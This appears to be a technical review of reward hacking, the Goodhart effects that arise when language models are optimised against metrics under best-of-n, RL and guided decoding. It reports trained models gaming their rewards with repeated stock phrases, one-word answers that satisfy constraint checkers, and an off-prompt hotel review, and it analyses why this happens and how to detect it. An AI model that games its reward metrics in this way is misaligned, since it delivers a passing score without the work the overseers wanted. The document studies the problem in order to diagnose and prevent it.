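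PPO with a KL penalty produced fluent sentences but hardly any variety. Two stock phrases from news sites made up 80% of 10,000 samples. "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" appeared 4,418 times, and a phrase beginning "Be the first to know" appeared 3,560 times.

A third run rewarded a text with its probability under GPT-2 if it got the label, and with zero otherwise. All 10,000 samples were the journalism sentence. That reward is highest for the single most probable passing text, so the run did what its objective required. The PPO run did not, because its exact optimum would have kept passing texts in their original proportions. Its two stock phrases were therefore a failure of training as well as of the metric.

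Training on translation metrics can produce text unrelated to the prompt. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) used minimum risk training, a method related to RL that takes 12 candidate translations of a sentence and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The metric was BLEURT, a neural metric that compares a translation with a reference. After training from English to German, the model translated 689 of 3,003 test sentences as the same clumsy German hotel review, which praised the location and the helpful staff. A version that differed by one capital letter appeared another 386 times.

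BLEURT gave this review 0.87 when the reference was "123" and 0.90 when the reference was "a". Yan and colleagues traced the review to the translation model's training data, which contained many similar hotel reviews. The base model could therefore already write something like it, and training on BLEURT made it the output for over a third of the test set. When they trained on BARTScore from German to English, the most common output was "Mallorca!" repeated. But when they trained on BLEURT, the other metrics held steady or improved in all three directions into English.

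Two papers from October 2026 show the same thing with scores that need no neural network. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) trained models on prompts with constraints such as "end every sentence with an emoji". The reward was the share of constraints the answer met, as checked by a program. Across five model set-ups, the share of test prompts whose constraints were met rose from 27.0% to 44.9%. Answer quality, which a language model rated from 1 to 10, fell from 4.51 to 2.96.

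When told to explain a Python function without repeating any word more than five times, the trained model answered only "config". It was also told to define four musical forms in a list with "!?!?" as the bullet point. It listed the four names with the correct bullets but didn't define any of them.

*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) tracked a similar training run. The model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, got the full reward only if its answer met every constraint. The median answer length fell from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 training steps and to 18 after 390. When a prompt asked for a chapter of alternate history in which no word appears more than four times, the model wrote "China" and got the full reward.

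Yoon and colleagues also found that training lowered answer quality by an average of 1.26 points on prompts where the model met the constraints both before and after training. Best-of-n with random tie-breaking would not have changed the mix of passing answers to these prompts, but with RL a habit rewarded on hard prompts can carry over to easy ones.

A stronger KL penalty protected quality mostly by preventing the model from learning. When the penalty was high enough to keep the smallest model's quality at its original level, training raised the share of prompts whose constraints were met only from 22.2% to 23.0%.

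Yoon and colleagues got worse results when they rewarded the same model for answers to which the original model assigned high probability, given the request without its constraints. The trained model wrote long, repetitive answers, averaging 1,677 tokens instead of 485, and quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. Rewarding probability only within a range set by the original model's own answers avoided both this problem and the one-word answers that the constraint-checking program had encouraged, though the gain in constraints met was smaller.

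### The same metric under selection and training

Most of these examples differ in task and metric as well as in method, so they alone don't show that selection is safer. BLEURT allows a rough comparison, because Kovacs and colleagues used it for selection and Yan and colleagues used it for training. The table shows the relative change in each score.

| Use of BLEURT | BLEURT | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
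| Selection among 128 samples, 14 language pairs | +6% | −20% | +0.4% |
| Training, English to German | +15% | −100% | −435% (below zero) |

Selection with BLEURT lowered word overlap but barely changed COMET, while training with BLEURT destroyed the translations. The hotel review apparently appeared too rarely among Gemini's samples to matter, if it appeared at all. The comparison is loose because the models, languages and COMET versions differ. Training also raised BLEURT further, so selection might look worse at the same gain in BLEURT.

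*Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models* (2023) used the same three metrics (BLEU, COMET and a reference-free version of COMET) for RL, for reranking and, in part, for MBR. Combining RL with MBR sometimes gave the best scores, but not consistently. These comparisons use automatic metrics, so they are better evidence about scores than about which errors each method introduced.

Selection can only return texts the base model writes, but this limit offers less protection than it seems to when the base model already writes the flawed texts. For example, suppose that under a constraint against repeating words, 5% of a base model's answers are very short notes, which pass 90% of the time, and the rest are full answers, which pass 2% of the time. Short notes then make up 70% of passing answers, and best-of-64 would return one 69% of the time, up from 5%, without any training. It wouldn't often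 return a one-word answer, though, unless the base model already wrote one now and then.

The methods' failures also look different. Selected texts are usually at least as fluent as the base model's. In the translation study, selecting with a single metric generally improved fluency in widely used languages but reduced accuracy in most language pairs. Because selection is done separately for each prompt, one phrase can't dominate the outputs unless the base model already writes it for many prompts. Steered text keeps some variety but can become less fluent as steering gets stronger, as happened with RAD, whose perplexity rose. Training can produce either word salad, as REINFORCE did, or a perfectly fluent sentence repeated thousands of times.

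### How to detect exploitation

A held-out scorer is the easiest check to run, but the choice of scorer matters a lot. Goldstein and colleagues tested their model on five sets of instructions before and after the training that produced "China".

| Test | What it checks | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| IFBench | Constraints that a program can check | +16.0 |
| IFEval | Constraints that a program can check | +5.2 |
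| LIFT-Bench | Constraints and content | +2.8 |
| ComplexBench | Constraints and content | −0.8 |
| AdvancedIF | Constraints and content | −1.8 |

IFBench uses types of constraint that weren't in the training data, so it is held out in the usual sense. But like the training reward, its program doesn't check content, and a one-word answer can pass both. Scores changed much less on the three tests that assess content. They fell slightly on ComplexBench and AdvancedIF, and rose by 2.8 points on LIFT-Bench, which Goldstein and colleagues built themselves. LIFT-Bench also includes constraints that a program can check, such as how often a word appears, and these may account for the rise.

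Human ratings can reveal more of a metric's flaws, but only if raters see the right texts. After strong detoxification, a random sample contains hardly any texts with high toxicity scores, so Welbl and colleagues showed annotators extra high-scoring texts and gave them less weight in the averages. Human ratings can also contradict a classifier's results. With prompts from tweets, the classifier classified output as toxic more often for African-American English than for White-aligned English (22% against 14%), even when the language model had been trained on filtered data. Annotators gave average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04 respectively, a difference well within the margin of error.

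Reading the highest-scoring outputs often reveals a flaw faster than computing an average. For example, a reader can see without statistics that "config" is a poor explanation. Amrhein and Sennrich first read the highest-scoring outputs, noticed wrong numbers, and then wrote a program to count them. The program also needed checking because it flagged valid changes, such as "3 pm" to "15:00". These false alarms made up about 3% of all numbers.

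Some simple counts can run throughout training. Goldstein and colleagues tracked the share of answers that scored at least 0.8 with fewer than 30 words, which reached 28.5% by step 180 and 38% by step 390. Counting repeated outputs would have caught the journalism sentence, which a fluency check would pass. It would have missed the REINFORCE samples shown, because each occurred only once in 10,000. Those samples can instead be recognized by the repeated words within each text. The count of repeated outputs should allow for small differences, or it would treat the two hotel reviews as different answers.

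### Why a second scorer can share the flaw

Two scorers trained on similar data tend to learn the same shortcuts. If toxic comments in a dataset mention gay people more often than harmless comments do, any classifier trained on it can lower its training error by treating the word "gay" as a sign of toxicity. A second classifier trained on similar comments will probably learn the same shortcut. If it does, its agreement with the first is weak evidence that the first is right.

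Suppose two scorers each give a score that is the sum of true quality, an error they share and an error of their own, all independent and normally distributed with variance 1. Choosing the best of 16 samples by the first score raises that score by an average of 1.77 standard deviations, or 3.06 points. Each component contributes a third of this gain, so true quality rises by 1.02. The second score rises by 2.04, because it includes both the quality and the shared error. Comparing the two gains correctly reveals that the first score exaggerates the improvement, but the second gain is still twice the true one. A scorer whose errors were all independent of the first scorer's would show a gain of 1.02 on average, even if its errors were larger.

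*Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) used metrics to filter the training data of translation models. A model trained on data selected with one metric scored higher on that metric and on related metrics, probably because these metrics share designs and training data. Filtering still raised scores on most metrics, so the improvement over randomly selected data may well be real, but the shared bias makes it hard to tell which filter is best.

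Yan and colleagues likewise found especially strong correlations between metrics built on the same pretrained model, but such metrics don't always share a flaw. They list BERTScore and BLEURT as both based on BERT, yet BERTScore fell below zero when training on BLEURT produced the hotel reviews. RAD's separate sentiment evaluator had a related weakness because it shared training data with the reward model.

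Checking the gains with a very different metric isn't enough to show whether they are real, because that metric may be poor. In the study by Kovacs and colleagues, chrF fell sharply when neural metrics selected the translations, and human raters didn't see an improvement either. But chrF's correlation with human error scores for Chinese to English was only 0.04, compared with 0.34 for one of the neural metrics, so its drop alone was little reason to distrust the gains. A narrow check can be more informative. For example, a program that compares the numbers in a translation with those in its source doesn't measure style, but it can detect a wrong year that COMET penalizes too little.

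## Why a rising score can stop serving the target

Selecting texts by their score on a metric makes the improvement look larger than it is, even if the metric's errors are random. A text can score highly because it is good or because the metric overrates it, and the top sample among many usually scores highly for both reasons. How the target changes as the score rises depends on the metric's errors on the highest-scoring texts.

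### Random error shrinks the gain but doesn't reverse it

Let the proxy score be S = T + Z, where T is the target and Z is an error independent of it. Suppose that T and Z both have normal distributions across the base model's texts for a prompt, and define

$$k = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(T) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

The covariance of T with S is Var(T), and so is the covariance of kS with S. The difference T − kS therefore has zero covariance with S. For jointly normal variables this means independence, so T − kS has the same average at every score, and

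$$\mathbb{E}[T \mid S = s] = \mathbb{E}[T] + k\,(s - \mathbb{E}[S])$$

Best-of-n looks only at S, so averaging this equation over the winners shows that the target gains k times as much as the proxy.

If the target and the error have equal variances, k is 1/2. Best-of-16 then raises the proxy by 1.77 of its own standard deviations and the target by half as much, 0.88 in the same units. The proxy's standard deviation is √2 times the target's, so the target rises by 1.25 of its own standard deviations. Selecting directly on the target would raise it by 1.77 standard deviations, so selecting on the proxy achieves 71% of the gain from a perfect metric.

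Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this the regressional form of the law, in which selecting on a proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the target. They point out that no inexact metric can avoid it. The effect leaves the target lower than the proxy predicts but does not make it fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* derives the same fraction and concludes that, if this were the only problem, the target would always rise with the proxy.

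That conclusion also holds when the target isn't normally distributed. *Whether or Where?* shows that for any bounded target, if the error is independent and normal with variance σ², the average target changes with the score at a rate of Var(T | S = s)/σ². A variance can't be negative, so the average target never falls as the score rises.

### When extreme scores are mostly error

The shape of the error distribution matters much more than the size of the error. Suppose half the base model's texts are good (T = 1) and half are bad (T = 0). A good text scores s when its error is s − 1, and a bad text scores s when its error is s. The odds that a text scoring s is good therefore depend on how much rarer an error of s is than an error of s − 1. The table gives the probability that such a text is good for three error distributions.

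| Score | Normal error (standard deviation 1) | Laplace error (scale 1) | Student's t error (3 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 64% |
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

With normal error, an error of 100 is so much rarer than an error of 99 that a text scoring 100 is almost certainly good. Laplace error has exponential tails, so each extra unit of error is rarer by the same factor and a higher score adds no information about the text. Student's t has much heavier tails. An error of 99 is only about 4% more likely than an error of 100, so a score that high gives almost no information about the text.

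*Whether or Where?* proves the same pattern for bounded targets in general. As n grows, the target under best-of-n approaches its maximum if the error is normally distributed, levels off above the base average if the error is Laplace, and returns to the base average if the error is heavy-tailed.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call an error heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. They prove that if such an error is independent of the target, its tail is regular enough and the target's tail is sufficiently lighter, then the average target value among texts scoring above a threshold returns to the average without selection as the threshold rises. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that whether over-optimising a metric is useless or harmful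 depends on the error's tail.

The target can be very slow to come back down as n grows. In simulations with n up to 512, *Whether or Where?* found clear declines for Student's t errors with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, the target was still rising at n = 512, although the same theorem implies that it must eventually come back down.

Independent error can't take the target below the base average, however heavy the error's tails are. Best-of-n gives more weight to higher scores, and a better text with the same error scores higher. Better texts therefore get at least as much weight on average as worse ones, at every n.

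### A loophole in the KL penalty

Heavy tails cause a different problem for RL. If the share of texts scoring above s is 1/s³, the average score is 1.5. One text in a million scores above 100, and those texts average 150. A model that writes one of them 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the base model, doubles the average score at a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats. With texts scoring above 1,000, the model gets the same gain by writing one only 0.1% of the time, and the divergence falls to 0.013 nats.

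Kwa and colleagues prove that, for any heavy-tailed score, some distribution reaches any average score, however high, with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. A light-tailed target hardly changes, because nearly all the output is still ordinary. They claim only that the KL penalty wouldn't rule out such a model, not that training would find it.

Best-of-n can't use the loophole, because it makes no text more than n times as likely. Producing those one-in-a-billion texts 0.1% of the time would take an n of at least a million, which corresponds to a KL divergence from the base model of about 12.8 nats. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) gives a related bound on the average score under best-of-n when the score's tail shrinks roughly like exp(−s^θ), which is heavy for θ below 1. The average then grows no faster than about (ln n)^(1/θ).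 This limits how fast the score can rise, but the target can still fall back to its base average.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested look light-tailed. A 7-billion-parameter model's scores for 16,000 chatbot responses were approximately normal. Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that wrote the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would add 13 nats of divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and a crude metric such as uncapped length could easily have heavier tails. Still, if the errors were light-tailed and independent of the target, the target wouldn't fall, but it did fall in OpenAI's experiments. Kwa and colleagues think this is most likely because the errors depend on the target.

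### When the top-scoring texts are worse

The base model described earlier writes negative reviews half the time, specific praise a quarter of the time and empty praise a quarter of the time. The classifier scores specific praise 0.90 and empty praise 0.99. If the aim is specific praise, best-of-n succeeds only when the n samples include some specific praise and no empty praise, which has probability 0.75ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ. This is 25% at n = 1, 31% at n = 2, 25% at n = 4 and 1% at n = 16.

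The score here correctly ranks praise above complaints but puts some praise in the wrong order, and none of this error is random. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the extremal form of Goodhart's law, in which selection moves into a region where the usual relation between metric and goal no longer holds. The metric may have been a simplification accurate only for ordinary cases, or the relation itself may change at the extreme. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers were always better, which will keep rewarding length after it stops helping. According to the paper, extremal effects probably account for most of the falls it measured.

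The overrated text can be rare. In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a model has three possible outputs.

| Output | Base probability | Proxy score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.62 | 0.9 |
| B | 49% | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| C | 2% | 0.64 | 0.4 |

The proxy looks good on ordinary samples because it scores A above B, and C rarely appears. Under best-of-n, average quality rises from 0.74 to 0.84 at n = 4, but falls below 0.74 by n = 19 and to 0.54 at n = 64.

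Bad texts can win best-of-n selection despite a lower average score if their scores vary more. For problems with checkable answers, Yano and colleagues model best-of-n as a comparison between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. If both groups' scores are normally distributed, the group with the higher average has the advantage at small n, and the group with the larger spread wins at large n.

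Suppose half of all answers are correct. The scores of correct answers average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, while those of incorrect answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5.

| n | Share of winners that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 16 | 61% |
| 64 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 21% |

An answer scoring above 3.5 is more likely to be wrong than right, but only 0.8% of answers score that high, so small n is safe. Yano and colleagues estimate the point where incorrect answers catch up as

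$$n^\star = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for correct (c) and incorrect (w) answers. Here the formula gives 7.4, while the true figure is about 64. They describe it as a leading-order estimate, and it relies on the approximation √(2 ln n), which is poor for small n. It does show how sensitive the crossover is. Reducing the incorrect answers' standard deviation from 1.5 to 1.25 moves the estimate from 7.4 to nearly 3,000.

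Ordinary accuracy tests can miss this. *Whether or Where?* reports a simulation in which low-quality texts had the noisiest scores. The proxy ranked 83% of pairs correctly, but the target still declined at large n.

### What a bounded metric changes

A classifier's probability can't exceed 1, so no rare text can score high enough to get around the KL penalty. Under the σ√(2·KL) ceiling with σ = 1/2, raising the average probability by 0.1 takes at least 0.02 nats of KL, and raising it by 0.4 takes at least 0.32. Kwa and colleagues recommend bounded or light-tailed scores for this reason, though they warn that a cap can be harmful if the target has rare, very large values, as a trader's profits do.

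Converting log odds to probabilities bounds the score but keeps the ranking, so best-of-n selects the same sample. If the highest log odds are mostly error, the highest probabilities are too.

Suppose the classifier rounds its scores so that specific and empty praise both get 1. With random tie-breaking, best-of-n returns specific praise with probability (1 − 0.5ⁿ)/2, which is 47% at n = 4 and levels off at 50% instead of falling to zero. In general, as n grows, the target approaches its average among the texts that share the top score. Rounding therefore helps if those texts are decent, but hurts if the score differences it removed were informative.

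### How many times the target can turn

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* presents a theorem that, for any bounded target, the average target under best-of-n either moves in one direction as n grows or has exactly one turning point. HedgeTune, the paper's method for choosing n, searches for that turning point.

The theorem is false as stated. Let the target be 1 for texts whose proxy rank lies between 0.4 and 0.8 or between 0.98 and 1, and 0 for all others. This could describe a metric that ranks decent texts above poor ones, ranks flashy nonsense above both, and puts a few excellent texts at the very top. The winner's rank is below u with probability uⁿ, so the average target is

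$$0.8^n - 0.4^n + 1 - 0.98^n$$

| n | Average target |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.29 |
| 12 | 0.28 |
| 50 | 0.64 |

The target rises, falls and rises again as n increases. Anyone who stopped at the first peak would choose n = 2 and miss the better results at n = 50.

The example meets all the theorem's conditions, so the mistake must be in the proof. The 2025 proof writes the slope of the curve as an average of the target times (1/n + ln u), a product that changes sign only once as u increases. It then applies the classical result that averaging a function over distributions like these can't produce more sign changes than the function has. But that result requires the function to be the same at every n, and here the sign change is at u = e^(−1/n), which moves from 0.61 at n = 2 to 0.98 at n = 50.

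*Whether or Where?* proves a correct version. With g(u) again as the average target at rank u, and V_n as the average target under best-of-n,

$$V_{n+1} - V_n = \int_0^1 u^n (1 - u)\, dg(u)$$

so the value of one more sample is a weighted sum of the rises and falls in g. In the example, g rises at 0.4, falls at 0.8 and rises at 0.98, which gives 0.6 × 0.4ⁿ − 0.2 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.02 × 0.98ⁿ. The first term is the largest at n = 1, the second soon overtakes it, and the third wins in the end. Best-of-n can smooth out turns in g, but it can't add any.

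A single peak does follow if g rises up to some rank v and falls after it. Dividing the integral by vⁿ multiplies the contribution at each rank u by (u/v)ⁿ. As n grows, this factor shrinks below v, where g rises, and grows above v, where g falls. The total can therefore go from positive to negative but never back. Empty praise and the three-output example both fit this condition. One has to check whether a real metric does, especially after averaging over prompts with different flaws.

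### What each explanation predicts

With independent normal error, the target rises k points for every point the proxy rises under both best-of-n and the exponential tilt. Both methods reweight texts by score alone, so plotting target against proxy should give the same straight line for both.

Independence guarantees more under ideal RL, where the target ends up with the same distribution as under a perfect metric at the same β, provided the average of exp(Z/β) is finite. This is because the tilt's weight exp(S/β) is the product of exp(T/β) and exp(Z/β), and the second factor has the same average for every value of T. The error only adds divergence, which is half the total when target and error are normal with equal variances. Weakening the penalty then never lowers the target, even with a capped error whose tail looks heavy, whereas best-of-n with the same error can lose most of its gain.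 So if the target falls during an RL run, either the errors depend on the target or training hasn't reached the tilted distribution.

When the relation between score and target reverses at the highest scores, best-of-n responds only to how the outputs rank, while the tilt also responds to the gaps between their scores. In the three-output example, best-of-n returns the bad output C more often than A from n = 35. C scores just 0.02 higher than A, so the tilt favors C only when β is below about 0.006. If C scored 5 instead of 0.64, best-of-n would behave the same, but the tilt would favor C at any β below about 1.4. A real RL run might also find an overrated text that the base model practically never writes, and g can't be used to predict that.

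Guided decoding, like RL, depends on score values, and the classifier's errors accumulate over tokens. Twenty independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, partly cancel, so their sum has a standard deviation of about 0.45. If the classifier instead overrates the same kind of word by 0.1 every time, twenty such words produce a total error of 2. As guidance gets stronger, random errors should therefore mostly slow the gain on the target, while a consistent bias should eventually make the target start to fall.

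The clearest test is whether best-of-n takes the target below the base average. Independent error can't do that, however heavy its tail, so a fall that far means the errors depend on the target. If the target falls but stays above the base average, one can plot the log of the share of bad texts scoring above s against s. *Whether or Where?* recommends this plot because the line bends downward for normal error, runs straight for Laplace error and flattens for heavy tails. Reading the top-scoring texts also helps. In a reversal they usually share a feature such as empty praise, while under independent error they are of ordinary quality and have nothing obvious in common.

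All these tests need labelled texts from near the top of the ranking. If the target ranges from 0 to 1, a flaw confined to the top 0.01% of texts can change the target's average by at most 0.01 at n = 100, but by as much as 0.63 at n = 10,000.

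## Measured curves of proxy and target under best-of-n and RL

Researchers must measure both the proxy and the target at many levels of selection pressure to find where raising the proxy score starts to lower the target. The standard sentiment test is unsuitable because the same classifier serves as both. The best measurements come from learned reward models. Researchers typically use a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and train a smaller proxy model on its labels. They then optimise against the proxy and score the same outputs with both models.

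Some of these findings carry over to a fixed classifier. Best-of-n treats every score the same way, so the KL formula, the estimator and the forecasts still apply. The target can also rise and then fall under any metric that overrates some of its top-scoring texts.

The numbers from these curves don't carry over to cheap metrics. The proxies in these experiments are usually trained on the base model's own outputs, so they rank ordinary samples fairly well and the target rises at first. A sentiment classifier trained on product reviews might misjudge even ordinary samples of fiction, and then the target might hardly rise at all. Findings about proxy size or the amount of training data also have no direct use for a classifier that nobody will retrain.

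### A large reward model in place of people

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* established this design in 2022. Its base models were GPT-3 models fine-tuned on human-written answers to a broad range of instructions. The gold model was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of base-model answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. Proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters were trained on 90,000 of these pairs and tested on the rest. Most experiments then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter base model against a proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO with no KL penalty.

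Imitating the gold model is easier than imitating people, because the labels contain no random noise and the proxies have the same architecture as the gold model. The gold model also makes mistakes, as shown in one of the paper's examples, where a 12-million-parameter proxy chose the answers to the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| n | Winning answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
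|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | "A sponge" | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A definition of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A definition of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Once there were enough candidates, the proxy's top-scoring answer was a wrong one. But the gold model also scored the pothole above the sponge, so even a perfect copy of it would have ranked those two in the wrong order. Gold scores on a single question are often erratic like this, and the curves become smooth only when scores are averaged over many questions.

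### Two formulas for the gold score

The paper writes d for √KL and sets the base model's average gold score to 0. The gold scores then follow

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

with separate values of α and β for each method and each proxy. Here β is a fitted coefficient, not the size of a KL penalty. For best-of-n, α is the initial slope and β controls how strongly the curve bends down. Since d² is the KL divergence, the first formula is also α√KL − β·KL, a gain that grows like the one for a normally distributed score, minus a fixed loss for every nat.

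Under best-of-n, the gold score has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the value of d at the maximum.) Under RL, the slope is α − β − β ln d, so the gold score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals βd.

With α = 1 and β = 0.25, chosen to give round numbers, the gold score for best-of-n peaks at 1 when d = 2 (4 nats), which corresponds to n = 147. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.24, the gold score for RL peaks at 1.08 when d = e^1.5 = 4.48 (20 nats).

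| KL divergence (nats) | n for best-of-n | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 147 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 60,000 | 0.66 | 1.02 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0.00 | 1.07 |
| 20 | 1.3 billion | −0.53 | 1.08 |

The best-of-n curve always returns to the base model's average at four times the KL divergence of its peak, and beyond that it predicts worse results than ordinary sampling. The RL curve is much flatter around its peak because ln d grows slowly.

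Halving β to 0.125 in the best-of-n example doubles the peak gold score to 2 and moves the peak from n = 147 to n = 24 million. In the experiments, both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly with the proxy's parameter count, and β fell as the proxy grew. For RL, α stayed about the same for all proxy sizes and only β changed. One can therefore estimate the peak for a new proxy size from the trend across the other sizes.

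More training data also helped, though the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not change the gold score, while training on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially. There was weak evidence that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons hold up equally well under optimisation, whatever their size and training data.

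### How far the formulas can be trusted

The best-of-n formula passed an unusually strict test by predicting gold scores well in runs done after its form was chosen. The researchers chose the form using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). Although n increased sixtyfold, d rose only from 2.4 to 3.2, so the extrapolation was fairly short. The RL formula also extrapolated well from low to high divergences, but the researchers already had those runs when they chose its form. The proxy scores didn't fit any simple formula.

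Neither formula can hold at every d. As n grows, a real best-of-n curve levels off at the gold score of the texts the proxy ranks highest, while the formula keeps falling. The RL formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, which the σ√(2·KL) ceiling rules out if the gold scores have light tails. Replacing ln d with ln(1 + d) makes that slope finite but gave much worse extrapolations. Replacing ln d with a power of d worked best when the exponent was small, which makes the curve nearly logarithmic anyway.

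*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) shows what can go wrong if one has only the proxy's curve. It compared three reward models using best-of-n on 1,000 prompts, with n up to 405. All three proxy scores rose with n. The ordinary reward model gave the highest proxy scores, but its selections got the lowest gold scores. A higher proxy curve wasn't good evidence of a better proxy, because each proxy has its own scale and the paper normalised the scores for plotting, but someone without a gold model might be tempted to compare the proxies that way.

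### RL uses more KL and peaks higher

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the gold score both rose and fell more slowly with KL divergence under RL than under best-of-n, partly because of the useless drift described earlier.

Plotting the gold score against the proxy score removes this problem, and the two methods then look much more alike. This fits the idea that both mostly shift probability toward texts the proxy rates highly. At first, though, RL needs a larger rise in the proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold score. Later it overtakes best-of-n and peaks at a higher gold score. This may be because RL can learn to produce good answers that the base model almost never produces, but the experiments don't establish the cause.

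Which method exploits the proxy more depends on what is held fixed. Best-of-n looks worse at a fixed KL divergence past its peak, while RL looks worse at a fixed proxy score early in optimization. If each method can be stopped at its own peak, RL does better in this experiment, at least before counting the compute used for training.

Surprisingly, the KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score. All the runs followed the same curve of gold score against KL, and a stronger penalty only made them stop earlier along it. The paper warns that this result could depend heavily on the training settings. Even the runs with no explicit penalty were somewhat restrained, because PPO limits each update.

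A 6-billion-parameter base model gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a better position. But the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold. With only two sizes, this is at best suggestive evidence that base model size has little effect on either.

The RL formula also predicts that retraining the proxy partway through a run would raise the final gold score. Splitting a run of total distance d into k equal stages, with a fresh reward model trained for each, would add βd ln k to the score if the coefficients stay the same and the distances are additive. In the example above, using two stages instead of one would raise the score at 20 nats from 1.08 to 1.82. The paper derives this result but doesn't test it, and retraining isn't an option when the metric is fixed.

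### Human judges preferred best-of-64

*WebGPT* compares best-of-64 and RL with human preference as the target. Both methods used the same reward model, trained on about 16,000 human comparisons, and started from a 175-billion-parameter model that had learned to browse the web by imitating people. Human judges preferred the best-of-64 answers to the starting model's answers 68% of the time. They preferred the RL model's answers to the starting model's 58% of the time.

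The proxy ranks the best of 64 samples above a single fresh sample 98.5% of the time. The drop to 68% in human judgments comes partly from the reward model's errors and partly from ordinary disagreement between people, which would keep the rate well below 98.5% even with a perfect proxy.

The paper suggests several reasons for RL's weaker result besides the extra websites that best-of-n can visit in 64 attempts. The reward model was trained mostly on answers from the imitation-trained model and on best-of-n selections, so it had seen the kind of text best-of-n produces, while RL could move away from that text. RL also needs its settings tuned, unlike best-of-n. The result may therefore depend as much on this particular reward model and training run as on the two methods.

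Tuning the starting model's number of training passes and sampling temperature closed much of its original gap with the RL model. Comparing RL with an untuned baseline would therefore have greatly overstated RL's benefit.

Running best-of-n on the RL model hardly improved on best-of-n alone. Both steps exploit the same reward model, and RL makes the samples more alike, so selection gains less. *WebGPT* proposed changing the RL objective to account for later selection, and *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) does this by training for max@k, the expected score of the best of k samples.

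### Can best-of-n results predict RL results?

Best-of-n needs no training, so it would be convenient if its results predicted how a proxy would behave under RL. Three studies have run both methods on the same sets of reward models.

The most encouraging result comes from mathematics, where the target is whether the answer is right. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) took 14 public reward models and drew 1,024 answers to each of 500 problems. They fitted the best-of-n formula to each proxy's curve and to the matching target curve, then divided the area between the two curves by the area under the target curve. A value near zero means the proxy and the target rise together.

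This measure correlated with how well the same reward models did in PPO training, with an r² above 0.7. That is useful because the measure uses only samples from the model before PPO training. It ranks reward models but doesn't predict when a particular PPO run will peak. It also requires over 500,000 generations and the correct answers, so Kim and colleagues looked for less demanding tests that correlate with it.

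In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) asked whether ordinary accuracy is enough to evaluate a reward model. They trained ten reward models on the same data, flipping a different share of the labels for each. They used each model in turn as the gold model and the other nine as proxies, giving 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured the gain in gold score from optimising the proxy as a fraction of the gain from optimising the gold model directly. The PPO runs had no KL penalty.

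| Accuracy measured on | Outcome measured on | Rank correlation, best-of-n | Rank correlation, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | All prompts | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Code | Code | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 0.61 | 0.15 |

Accuracy predicted best-of-n results better than PPO results in every row. The difference is clearest in mathematics, where a proxy's accuracy predicted the quality of the answers it would select fairly well, but had almost no value for predicting how well a model trained on it would do. Wen and colleagues suggest that different types of prompts influence one another during PPO.

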